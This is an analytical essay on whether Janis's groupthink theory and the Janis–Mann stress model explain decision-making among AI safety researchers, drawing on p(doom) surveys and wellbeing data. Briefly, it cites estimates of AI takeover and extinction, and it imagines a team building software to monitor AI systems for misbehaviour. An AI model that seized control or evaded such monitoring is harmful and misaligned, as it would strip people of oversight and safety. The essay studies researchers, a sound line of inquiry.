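# Existential stakes, short timelines and decision stress among AI safety researchers

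## Janis's groupthink theory and the question about AI safety researchers

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for the poor decisions that groups make when their members want agreement so much that they stop judging their options critically. He introduced the idea in the early 1970s to explain how able people in American governments had made disastrous decisions. He went on to list the conditions that make such failures more likely, including high stress from an outside threat combined with low hope of finding a better solution than the one the leader favours.

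Many AI safety researchers think that AI could soon cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and some doubt that anyone has a good plan for preventing it. At first glance, their situation closely resembles the condition Janis described. If the resemblance is real, they may have settled on a strategy too soon, more because of stress than evidence.

### The decisions behind the theory

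Janis started his groupthink theory from the Bay of Pigs invasion. In 1961 President Kennedy and a small circle of advisers sent a brigade of Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and within days Castro's forces had killed or captured all of them. Johnson (2001), in *Effects of Groupthink on Tactical Decision-Making*, a US Army monograph, writes that the plan rested on six false assumptions and that the planners had enough information to see this beforehand.

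Janis was puzzled that such capable people had taken part in the decision to launch the Bay of Pigs invasion. In *Groupthink*, an early draft of his account, he named Robert McNamara, Dean Rusk and the historian Arthur Schlesinger among them, and ruled out stupidity as an explanation. Schlesinger had objected strongly in a memorandum but kept mostly quiet in the meetings, for which he later reproached himself. The president's brother Robert took him aside at a birthday party and told him that the president had made up his mind and that everyone should now help. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked the members one by one for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger, the one man there whose serious doubts he knew about.

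Janis found the same pattern in the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the decision to push into North Korea in 1950 and the escalation of the Vietnam War between 1964 and 1967. When Admiral Kimmel, the commander at Pearl Harbor, heard from his intelligence chief that the navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers, he joked about it. Janis contrasted these cases with two decisions he thought were made well, the Marshall Plan for post-war Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. The missile crisis is the more informative comparison because Kennedy was working with essentially the same men who had approved the Bay of Pigs landing, but had changed how they deliberated.

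### How the wish for agreement does its damage

Janis called the central process in groupthink concurrence-seeking, the tendency of group members to strive for agreement. He mainly meant that members of a warm and loyal group feel an inner pull against causing disunity and so come to believe that the proposed plan is sound, rather than that they stay silent out of fear. The psychologist Clark McCauley, who reanalysed Janis's cases in 1989, thought this explanation was incomplete. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports his judgement that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, members agreed in public but kept their doubts private. The distinction matters when looking for groupthink in an existing community, because an anonymous survey can reveal private disagreement but won't detect groupthink in people who have convinced themselves to agree.

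*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) lists Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink under his three headings. Members overestimate their group, believing it invulnerable and inherently moral. They close their minds, explaining away warnings and stereotyping outsiders. They also push one another towards uniformity by censoring themselves, assuming that silence means consent, pressuring dissenters, and acting as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader. Janis thought such a group considers too few alternatives and objectives, searches poorly for information and reads it selectively. It also fails to examine the risks of its preferred choice, reconsider the options it rejected, or make contingency plans.

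The list of symptoms is long and not obviously unified. Jeanne Longley and Dean Pruitt, whom a McGraw Hill textbook quotes, complained in 1980 that half of the symptoms had no connection with concurrence-seeking. Janis set a strict standard for diagnosing groupthink, and most casual accusations fall far short of it. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, quotes Janis's rule that a few symptoms are not enough, and that an investigator must find "practically all the symptoms" along with the antecedent conditions and the defects in the decision.

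Janis's symptoms also lean towards overconfidence, which makes them an awkward fit for pessimistic researchers. According to Kretchmar (2021), in *Groupthink*, the political scientist Paul 't Hart and colleagues later distinguished groupthink that grows out of an overly optimistic view of the likely outcome from groupthink that grows out of a pessimistic one. If AI safety researchers have a groupthink problem, it is more likely to be the pessimistic kind, though people who expect disaster can still be overconfident about their own remedy.

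### The three groups of antecedents

Janis sorted the conditions that favour groupthink into three groups, which Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out in a diagram:

- Cohesion is the strength of members' attachment to the group. Janis held that groupthink needs at least a moderate amount of it, though cohesion alone does not produce groupthink.
- Structural faults are weaknesses in how the group works: insulation from outsiders, a leader who is not impartial, no norms requiring methodical procedure, and members who share a background and an ideology.
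- A provocative situation is one that puts the group under stress, either from an external threat or from a temporary loss of self-esteem after recent failures, an overly difficult task or a moral dilemma.

The stress condition is part of the provocative situation. In Aldag and Fuller's diagram, it reads "high stress from external threats with low hope of better solution than leader's". *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, a 1992 set of experiments by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, uses slightly broader wording, in which the favoured solution may come from the leader "or influential group members".

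Hope here means hope of finding a better plan than the favoured one, not hope that the favoured plan will work. People who are fairly sure their plan will fail still fall outside the condition if they think better plans exist. The word "threat" is also narrower than it looks. Kennedy's advisers did not expect to die at the Bay of Pigs, and Turner and colleagues point out that Janis defined threat as a possible lowering of self-esteem and as fear of failure or defeat.

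### How stress entered the theory

Janis was interested in stress long before he wrote about groupthink. Montgomery College's *Groupthink* traces the theory to his work on the American Soldier Project, where he studied how extreme stress affects group cohesiveness. His early draft on groupthink also mentions a crisis that puts everyone under intense strain. Yet his 1972 book, *Victims of Groupthink*, did not list stress as an antecedent. Esser counts four antecedents in the book: cohesion, insulation, a lack of impartial leadership and a lack of methodical procedures. The book instead described groupthink as a way of relieving stress, in which members eased the pain of deciding by suppressing criticism.

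For the revised edition of 1982, Janis analysed Watergate, in which President Nixon and his closest aides tried to cover up the White House's part in the burglary of the Democratic Party's headquarters. He came to regard the affair as his best example of groupthink. He inferred two new antecedents from it, high stress from external threats and homogeneity of members' ideology, and added them to his list.

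Some version of the condition, high stress with little hope, was probably in print five years before the Watergate analysis. Kretchmar credits a list that includes it to *Decision Making*, the 1977 book by Janis and Leon Mann on how people cope with painful choices, and Aldag and Fuller adapted their diagram from a page of the same book. But the 1972 theory lacked the condition, so the part of Janis's theory that bears most directly on AI safety researchers is a later addition. The case he used to work it into the theory concerned a core group of five men whose main fear was presumably exposure, which makes it weak support for a claim about how people behave when they expect the end of the world.

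### AI safety research and its vocabulary

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. They work at the companies that build the systems, and at universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes. The field covers many kinds of harm, but the suspicion of groupthink falls mostly on the people who worry about catastrophe, for instance that systems more capable than humans will pursue goals nobody chose and that nobody will be able to stop them.

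Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and a system that does well in training can behave quite differently in situations its training did not cover. A pessimist about alignment expects AI systems to become dangerous before researchers solve this problem.

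Timelines are a person's forecast of when AI will reach some transformative level of ability, such as doing the work of the best human scientists. "Short" timelines usually means a few years. People use different milestones, so two people who name the same year may be forecasting different events. A single year also leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. Someone whose median is 2030 still gives even odds that the milestone comes later.

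P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People usually state it as a percentage, often informally. The figure depends on what they count as doom, what period they consider, and whether they assume governments and companies will change course in time.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the suspicion about AI safety researchers runs like this:

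1. Researchers believe that the threat from AI is extreme.
2. They believe that time is short.
3. They have little hope of finding a better plan than the one the field already favours.
4. These beliefs produce stress, and the stress makes groups of researchers seek agreement.
5. Strategy in the field has therefore closed too early.

Premises 1 to 3 are about what people believe, so surveys and the researchers' own writing can help settle them. Of these, only the premise about time has no counterpart in the wording of Janis's condition, so a critic who relies on short timelines is extending that condition. Aldag does note that Janis had in mind situations where severe threats, and often time limits, rule out careful thought. After studying the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, Gregory Moorhead and colleagues proposed giving time pressure a more prominent place among the causes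 of groupthink.

Premise 4 is the argument's main psychological claim, and it could fail in two ways. Someone may sincerely assign a high probability to catastrophe and still work calmly, and stress, where it exists, may not push people towards agreement. The argument also depends on how strictly one reads the theory. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, describe a strict reading on which groupthink occurs only when all the antecedents are present, an additive reading on which each antecedent makes it worse, and a looser reading on which the result depends on the particular combination. On the strict reading, the critic would have to show cohesion, insulation and the other antecedents as well as extreme stakes and low hope.

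Showing that researchers agree is not enough to establish premise 5. Premature closure means settling on a choice while further search would still justify the time and effort, and when time really is short, stopping early can be the right decision. The word "therefore" also requires evidence that stress caused the premature closure, since shared funders or training could have led researchers to converge too soon without stress.

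### A research field is not a cabinet

Janis wrote about small groups, and he thought his findings might apply to business and other fields only where small, cohesive groups make the decisions. His typical case has a leader with the power to decide, a handful of advisers and a definite question to settle. AI safety research has many groups, some of them rivals, and no one can make decisions that bind them all. Any strategy the field has is the sum of many separate choices about which jobs to take, which projects to fund and which problems to work on, so it is hard to say whose plan would count as "the leader's". The broader wording in Turner and colleagues, which includes influential members, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

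Other writers have already applied the theory more broadly. Rose lists a study of the baseball umpires' decision to strike in 1999, which suggested that groupthink can apply to larger groups, and a 2009 paper by Klein and Stern that drew a parallel between groupthink and academia. Academia is the closer comparison for AI safety researchers, since the umpires had a single decision to make, but it is less clear how groupthink would work there. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to enter the field, where they read much of the same work and may apply to the same funders. All this could lead them to think alike even if nobody suppressed a doubt in a meeting.

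A critic can respond by looking at decision groups within the field, such as a company's leadership, a grant committee or a research team, and asking whether Janis's conditions hold there. Or the critic can drop Janis's mechanism and argue from recruitment and funding. The reasoning tends to go wrong when the critic conflates these arguments, since a bad meeting in one team is little evidence about hundreds of other researchers, and finding that they share an assumption doesn't prove that any meeting went badly.

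### Groupthink and truth

To call a belief or decision groupthink is to criticize how people reached it, which leaves open whether they were right. Janis conceded, as Kretchmar notes, that a defective decision process sometimes ends in success. Rose's survey includes a study of the 1990–91 Gulf crisis that found groupthink together with a good outcome, though Rose considers its arguments weak. Still, a defective process makes a bad outcome more likely. Esser reports that Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth scored 19 American decisions in international crises between 1947 and 1973 and found that those with more defects in the process tended to turn out worse for American interests and to raise international conflict.

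If forty researchers give the same p(doom) because they all took it from one respected colleague, their forty estimates provide roughly as much evidence as one, though the copying doesn't make the colleague's argument any better or worse.

Critics of AI safety may be tempted to compare its researchers to a religious sect that Kretchmar discusses as an example of groupthink. In the 1950s the sect's leader told some twenty-five followers that messages from another planet had warned of the Earth's imminent destruction. They quit their jobs, gave away possessions and cut themselves off from the people around them. The sect had a directive leader and poor habits of seeking information, so the diagnosis fits reasonably well. But an outsider could reasonably reject the prophecy without knowing anything about the group's dynamics, because the supposed messages were not evidence that the Earth would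 be destroyed. Whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe likewise depends on facts about AI and about the people who build and govern it. Either side of that dispute can also accuse the other of groupthink, since a group can wrongly agree that there is no danger, as Admiral Kimmel's group did in one of Janis's original cases.

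## How threat, hope and time shape decisions: the Janis–Mann model

Janis's stress condition is part of a more general theory of how individuals make painful choices, which he and Leon Mann published in 1977. They thought that important decisions are stressful in themselves, and that people often choose badly because they are trying to get rid of the stress. Most decision theorists at the time assumed that decision makers stayed calm, even if they lacked information or the capacity to process it.

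Janis and Mann called their model a conflict theory because it describes a person who wants both to take a course of action and to reject it. *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986), a master's thesis that tested the theory on business executives, sets out its main assumptions. A decision causes more stress the more goals the person expects to sacrifice, and the more those goals matter. Stress also grows with the person's commitment to their current course of action. So a researcher who has spent five years on one approach to alignment should find a challenge to it more stressful than a newcomer would.

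### Four questions and five patterns

In the model, a person who receives a warning or notices an opportunity faces four questions in order:

1. Are the risks serious if I don't change what I am doing? Someone who answers no carries on without looking at alternatives. Janis and Mann called this unconflicted adherence.
2. Are the risks serious if I do change? Someone who answers no switches to whichever alternative stands out, without much thought. This is unconflicted change.
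3. Is it realistic to hope for a better solution? A no leads to defensive avoidance.
4. Is there enough time to search and deliberate? A no leads to hypervigilance, and a yes leads to vigilance.

In the model, "maybe" counts as "yes" for every question, so the only optimism vigilance requires is thinking that a better plan might exist and that there might be time to look for it.

Unconflicted adherence and unconflicted change both come from too little stress. Janis and Mann considered both patterns defective because the person never examines the option that seems safe. The model therefore predicts that people who dismiss the danger of AI will make poor decisions, as will people who despair over it.

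People resort to defensive avoidance when every option looks dangerous and they have given up on finding a better one. They try not to think about the problem, and may put the decision off or leave it to someone else. They may also "bolster" the least bad option by exaggerating its advantages and playing down its drawbacks, which can look like confidence to an outsider.

A hypervigilant person still wants a way out but doesn't believe there is time to find one properly. They become very anxious, glance at the most obvious options and take the first that seems to promise escape. In *The Effects of Hypervigilance on Decision-Making During Critical Incidents*, Junger (2018) points out that the word causes confusion, because police trainers use it for a desirable alertness to danger, whereas Janis and Mann meant something close to panic. Junger's main example is the transit police officer who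 shot Oscar Grant dead in Oakland in 2009. An expert witness said hypervigilance led the officer to confuse his pistol with his Taser. A mistake made within seconds is a poor guide to choices that researchers make over months, but it shows how extreme a state the term can cover.

Janis and Mann thought vigilance was the only sound pattern. It has seven criteria, which are roughly the opposites of the defects Janis found in groupthink decisions. A vigilant decision maker searches widely and takes new information seriously even when it is unwelcome. Janis and Mann imagined scoring each criterion from zero to ten, so a decision can be more or less vigilant.

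### Whether extreme stakes are enough

In the model, someone who sees great danger in every option but also has hope and time becomes vigilant. Janis's favourite example of a good decision, the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, was made under extreme threat. According to Esser, Clark McCauley later argued that Kennedy's advisers made two decisions that October. They quickly agreed that the United States needed a tough military response, which McCauley attributed to groupthink, and then carefully considered what form it should take before choosing a naval blockade. If McCauley is right, the same people decided badly and then well under the same threat, so the size of the threat can't explain the difference.

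The four questions make the theory look clearer on this point than it is. Janis and Mann also wrote that vigilance comes from moderate stress and that very high stress damages thinking. Since stress grows with the importance of the goals at risk, a threat to everyone's life might push it past the moderate range whatever the person believes about hope and time. Alternatively, believing that there is hope and enough time might keep stress moderate even when the stakes are enormous. A critic who argues from extreme stakes alone needs the first reading, but the four questions, the more specific statement of the theory, favour the second.

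### Low hope and short time

In the Janis–Mann model, pessimism and short timelines cause different failures. Loss of hope leads to defensive avoidance, and lack of time leads to hypervigilance. The groupthink argument about AI safety tends to combine pessimism and short timelines into a single state of desperation.

The two failures should also look different. Hypervigilant researchers would be visibly hurried, searching for options superficially and adopting plans mainly because they were available. They might drop those plans just as fast. Researchers in defensive avoidance might not hurry at all. They would postpone strategic reviews, avoid people who bring bad news, and keep finding new arguments for what they already do. More time would help the hypervigilant group but do little for the avoiders, who need a reason to think that a better option exists.

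Suppose the head of a small AI safety team has to choose its research direction. The team builds software that monitors AI systems for signs of misbehaviour. She fears that this kind of monitoring will fail on more capable systems, so continuing with it carries a serious risk. Changing direction also carries a serious risk, because the team would lose most of its expertise. The model's prediction depends on whether she thinks a better direction might exist and whether she expects transformative AI in two years or in ten.

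If she has high hope and ten years, she should be vigilant. She draws up a long list of directions, asks people who consider monitoring a dead end to explain why, and tries a few alternatives on a small scale. She also decides in advance what results would make her change course again.

If she has high hope but only two years, the prediction depends on how long she thinks a proper search would take. If she thinks comparing the options requires a year of pilot projects, she will feel that she has no time, and will tend to look only at the two or three ideas everyone is discussing and move the team to whichever sounds best that week. But if she thinks a month of reading and argument would be enough, the model predicts vigilance despite her short timelines, because Janis and Mann's fourth question is about the time available for deciding, not the time until disaster.

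A researcher who has little hope of finding a better option and thinks she has ten years should respond with defensive avoidance. Delay is the easiest form of avoidance because no deadline is near. She renews the monitoring project each year and keeps postponing the strategy review, or says the decision is up to the funder.

Low hope with two years left is the case that most resembles the suspicion about AI safety researchers. The model again predicts defensive avoidance, because the question of hope comes before the question of time, and the team leader has already answered no. Delay is harder to excuse with so little time, so she is more likely to bolster, and to persuade herself and her team that monitoring will work on more capable systems. Defensive avoidance is harder to distinguish from hypervigilance here, though. Janis and Mann described the hypervigilant person as beginning to lose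 hope of finding a solution in time, and a team leader with two years left might feel that too.

When the four questions are answered in order, eight extra years matter only if she has hope. Short timelines therefore add little to a criticism based on the researchers' pessimism. A critic who relies on short timelines has to assume that the researchers still have hope.

Her p(doom) also doesn't determine which case she is in. She could put it at 90% and still have hope, if she thinks another research direction would bring it down to 85%. Her low hope might also be correct. If she has compared the alternatives carefully and monitoring is the best thing her team can do, she has good reason to stop searching. Stopping becomes defensive avoidance if she then refuses to hear evidence that monitoring is failing.

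### From avoidance to agreement

Janis and Mann described groupthink as "a collective pattern of defensive avoidance" (quoted in Aldag and Fuller). Groupthink and individual defensive avoidance arise under almost the same conditions. Janis and Mann wrote that individuals turn to defensive avoidance after "loss of hope about finding a better solution than the least objectionable one". The stress condition for groupthink is a loss of hope about finding a better solution than the leader's plan.

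In his early draft, Janis gave a reason why people who are avoiding a painful problem end up agreeing with one another. When group members disagree about whether a plan is too risky, they start to worry that they are about to make a serious mistake. Each of them then has to admit troubling uncertainties and look for better information. Agreement spares them this, so they emphasize the points they agree on and leave their differences unexplored.

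His account of the Vietnam War includes an example of group bolstering. In the autumn of 1964, before the bombing of North Vietnam began, some of President Johnson's policy-makers predicted that six weeks of air strikes would bring the enemy to peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if six weeks weren't enough, the answer was that another four certainly would be.

In this account, groupthink is collective defensive avoidance, so a critic who argues that short timelines lead to groupthink has to add a step that Janis and Mann didn't supply. People in a panic may well copy each other, but that is a different process from protecting a shared plan against doubt. Whether stress leads to agreement is also in question. Esser describes a statistical analysis of ten historical cases in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues found only a weak connection between a provocative situation and concurrence-seeking.

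According to McGraw Hill, the political scientist Alexander George thought Janis had failed to impress on readers that concurrence-seeking arises under severe decisional stress, so many missed the role of stress and some applied the theory where it didn't belong. On George's reading, unanimity in a relaxed research community may be a problem, but not the one Janis described. George was also concerned that nobody had identified observable signs of concurrence-seeking, which makes it hard to detect even in groups that are clearly under stress.

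### Tests of the model

Janis and Mann built their theory on research into how people respond to warnings of floods, tornadoes, air raids or serious illness. They expected it to hold for everyday executive decisions too, as long as the decision maker could see at least one mildly worrying consequence. Tait quotes Ramon Aldag's objection, from a 1980 review of their book, that nearly all its solid evidence came from situations such as awaiting major surgery or fleeing a fire, which are much more stressful than anything executives usually face. AI safety researchers are an awkward case for both sides of this dispute because they believe the stakes are higher than in any flood, but they make their decisions in offices, with no visible danger.

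Some early experiments tested whether making a decision is stressful. In 1969 Mann, Janis and a colleague made students choose between a nasty taste and a loud noise, and found that the students' hearts beat fastest when they announced their choice. Janis and Mann concluded that having to decide causes stress. Tait points out that the prospect of the taste or the noise would explain the result equally well. Janis and Mann conceded that nobody had yet designed a decisive test of their model.

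Ronald Perry and colleagues tried to test the model in 1982 by interviewing 230 people who lived at three distances from Mount St Helens while the volcano threatened to erupt. They expected those who lived closer to see more risk and so to respond differently. But people at all three distances saw about the same risk, so the researchers couldn't compare responses to different levels of perceived risk. They still claimed support for the model because everyone seemed to see high risk and to be seeking information. Tait rightly dismisses this as classification after the fact. Michael Brecher's study of Israel's crises in 1967 and 1973 was more encouraging. He concluded that decision makers considered their options more carefully as stress rose to a moderate level, and less carefully once it became intense. Janis and Mann predicted this pattern, though two crises in one country can't establish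 it.

Tait's own test was much larger. In the autumn of 1984 she sent questionnaires to about 950 manufacturing companies in Michigan. She analysed the answers of executives at 263 of them that had recently opened or expanded a plant, or were planning to. The executives rated how stressful, rushed, risky and important the decision had been, and Tait combined the ratings into a single stress score. She then compared this score with four measures of vigilance, all of which should peak at moderate stress if the model is right.

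| Average answer | Low stress | Moderate stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alternatives considered | 3.17 | 3.67 | 2.92 |
| Number of site characteristics researched | 10.83 | 12.33 | 9.76 |
| Estimation of risks and costs (rating) | 3.49 | 3.81 | 4.10 |
| Re-examination of alternatives (rating) | 2.60 | 2.69 | 3.34 |

Only the number of alternatives gave the model any support, and even that result was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The number of characteristics researched also peaked at moderate stress, but the executives varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The two ratings rose with stress across the whole range. Tait thought that the most stressed executives might have been brooding over their options rather than weighing them well. She also noted that a shortage of workable sites might have caused the stress in the one supportive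 result, rather than stress cutting the search short.

The survey provides almost no evidence about hope. Tait came closest to measuring Janis and Mann's third condition with a question on whether the executives initially lacked confidence that they could find the best solution. The answers had almost no relation to the other stress items, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.01, so she left the question out of the stress score, which combined time pressure with importance and risk. Her results therefore can't show whether low hope and short time lead to different failures, though they do count against the simple claim that moderate stress is best. The executives were also recalling decisions up to five years old, and even the most stressful plant opening may have been only moderately stressful compared with a real emergency.

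Tait came to doubt that anyone could test the full model. An experiment that caused extreme stress would be unethical, and people who are deceiving themselves can't be expected to report it accurately. By Janis and Mann's own list of behaviours, unconflicted adherence and defensive avoidance differ on only one criterion. They used Admiral Kimmel as an example of defensive avoidance before Pearl Harbor, but when he joked about the missing aircraft carriers he may just have felt safe, which would make it unconflicted adherence. Anyone watching AI safety researchers from outside would have the same difficulty telling whether a team that sticks to its plan is avoiding a painful doubt or has no doubt.

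One experiment did try to manipulate hope about a man-made threat to civilization. In *Coping with serious threat*, a Yale study of attitudes to the nuclear arms race, participants first answered a survey about how they saw the danger of nuclear war and how involved they were in confronting it. In a later session they watched a film that made the danger vivid. Half then received a message meant to raise their hope of averting a nuclear war, and the other half received a control message. The experiment was meant to test whether those who received the hopeful message would face the threat more and avoid it less. But there was no sign that the message had made anyone more hopeful, so the experiment could neither support the model nor count against it. Even if the message had worked, the results might not have settled the matter, because hope of averting a war is not the same as hope of finding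 a better arms policy.

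## Belief in catastrophe and the strain on researchers

The groupthink argument about AI safety begins with the claim that researchers believe they face an extreme threat. Writers on groupthink have used "threat" to mean danger to people's lives, failure of the group's mission, or loss of the group's self-esteem. The belief that AI could kill everyone is about danger to life, the meaning that fits Janis's own definition least well.

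### Danger, failure and self-esteem

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers had reason to fear death, failure and disgrace. A nuclear war could have killed them and their families, the Soviet missiles might have stayed in Cuba, and men who had approved the Bay of Pigs landing could have humiliated themselves over Cuba again. When they planned that landing, they risked only failure and disgrace. Janis blamed groupthink for the decision to land, not for the handling of the missile crisis, so going by his own cases, a group can fall into groupthink without being in danger.

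Turner and colleagues consider Janis's definition of threat, which focuses on self-esteem and defeat, consistent with a broader one from stress research that covers any potential harm or loss. The risk of extinction threatens everybody under the broader definition, but under Janis's it threatens a group only if the members would experience extinction as their own failure. A history teacher who reads that AI might kill her may be in danger, but extinction wouldn't be her failure. For an alignment researcher it would also be a defeat, because he has taken on the job of preventing it.

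Janis's list of the antecedents of groupthink counts low self-esteem separately from external threats. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, uses the term "internal stress" for stress that comes from failures, overly hard tasks and moral dilemmas. But Turner and Pratkanis combine the two into a single condition of high stress with low self-esteem and little hope. By their definition, a critic would also have to show that AI safety researchers feel inadequate, and a high p(doom) is not evidence that they do.

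Janis's concept of internal stress may describe these researchers better than external stress. Some of them suspect that they can't align a system more capable than humans, and those who work at AI companies may wonder whether they should be helping to build such systems. But Janis meant a temporary loss of self-esteem, and neither of these worries is likely to pass in a few weeks.

### How likely researchers think catastrophe is

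The best recent figures for leading safety researchers come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders and thinkers who work on extinction risks. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports answers from the 59 who agreed to publication. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Nine people put the risk at 70% or more.

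The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also include risks from nuclear war and engineered diseases. Disempowerment is a much looser idea than extinction. One respondent thought extinction was less than 10% likely but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad.

An exchange in the comments on the survey shows how much the definition of doom can matter. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimates that a takeover would kill around half of the people now alive, on average, and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Together these figures imply a 17.5% chance that a person alive today will die in a takeover (0.35 × 0.5) and roughly a 9% chance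 of human extinction (0.35 × 0.25). The same beliefs could therefore produce a p(doom) of 35% or 9%, depending on whether losing control counts as doom. The higher figure may be the relevant one for Janis's purposes, because a researcher whose job is to keep humans in control has failed in any takeover, even if everyone survives.

Estimates also vary greatly depending on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper about an event at Harvard University, compares the audience's answers with those from Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers in general.

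| Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The lowest answer among the 59 safety leaders was 5%, which was the median answer among AI researchers. The Harvard audience was gloomier than the safety leaders, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes partly to self-selection and partly to a change in the question's wording. Self-selection affects the safety leaders' answers too, since people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it. One critic of the summit poll estimated that its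 invitees represent perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

AI researchers in general may have become more worried since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. But people can want a slowdown for many reasons. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Ananya Karanam, a team member, their answers differed greatly from the extinction warnings in the headlines. Some of the gap between safety researchers and their colleagues may come from what each group has read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts knew little about the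 core ideas of AI safety.

On this evidence, most leading safety researchers believe that catastrophe is a serious possibility, but they disagree widely about how likely it is. A researcher who puts the chance at 14% might reasonably want a quite different strategy from one who puts it at 50%. The spread is also weak evidence against the idea that the field has pressured its members into a single view, though people can disagree about the probability and still agree on what to do.

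### From a probability to a fear

People who give a high estimate of the risk aren't necessarily frightened. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of modern AI, has put it at between 10% and 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess", as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People at AI companies can also say 10% just to mean that nobody knows.

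Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the post, which Zeteo reproduced in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. He then told the BBC that staff were "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

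Coxon's account of his colleagues' feelings is second-hand, and he is not a neutral witness because he had just resigned in protest. He also worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, rather than on safety. Hubinger does work on safety, but he confirmed only a belief, not any strain it might cause.

### The Greenberg survey

The most useful data on strain come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg's company Clearer Thinking, which develops psychological tools. Greenberg described the results in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that tackle major global problems. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

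Respondents picked the difficulties they faced from a list, and the median person picked six. The most common was trouble switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). About half (52%) said these difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet Greenberg found very few people with what he would call a clinical disorder, such as generalised anxiety disorder or major depression.

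People have since quoted these figures as evidence about AI safety workers, sometimes mentioning the wider sample only in a footnote. Clearer Thinking invited people who worked, or had once worked, on high-impact problems, including climate change, animal welfare and global health as well as AI safety. Other respondents were building the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. So the 68% may include people who worry about factory farming and consider AI a distraction.

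The sample was also small and self-selected. Even with a random sample of 80 people, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The invitation announced a survey about psychological challenges, which probably attracted people who had some, though others may have been too exhausted to respond. The survey is good evidence that many people in this kind of work are struggling, but it doesn't establish what proportion of AI safety researchers are.

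Only 22% of the respondents reported fear of death, far fewer than reported imposter syndrome or guilt. If that holds for the AI safety researchers among them, they worry more about letting people down than about dying, which is closer to Janis's definition of threat than the talk of extinction would suggest. But Janis was interested in members protecting their shared view of the group, whereas imposter syndrome is a fear about oneself, which a researcher can have precisely because she thinks so highly of her colleagues.

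The large number who had considered leaving also suggests this. Resigning would not protect anyone from a rogue AI, but it might relieve researchers of the sense that they are responsible for preventing one, or just let them think about the risk less.

Other reports suggest that some people are more seriously affected than the survey's typical respondent. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on the psychological burden on staff at the UK government's AI safety institute, which tests AI companies' advanced models. Lee Won-ji (2026) writes in *Are We Making a Monster?*, a Korean newspaper article based on that report, that several employees had taken leave because of psychological difficulties. Unlike many in Greenberg's sample, these people worked in AI safety, but a newspaper looking for distressed employees will find them in most large organisations.

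### Existential stakes or ordinary working conditions

People in the field disagree about why their colleagues are struggling. One explanation is that it is hard to relax when you think everyone might die. The moral stakes can make people feel guilty about resting even if they work normal hours, because there is always more they could do to reduce the risk. One of Greenberg's respondents, whom Luisa Rodriguez quoted on the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough" because the need is effectively unlimited.

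The sceptics reply that this explanation is flattering because it makes distress a sign of how important the work is. The real causes, they say, may be long hours, insecure posts and competition for status, as in many other ambitious professions. Rodriguez and Greenberg partly supported this view. Greenberg described people competing over who can work themselves the hardest, and Rodriguez admitted that part of her wants to work hard so that others will admire her.

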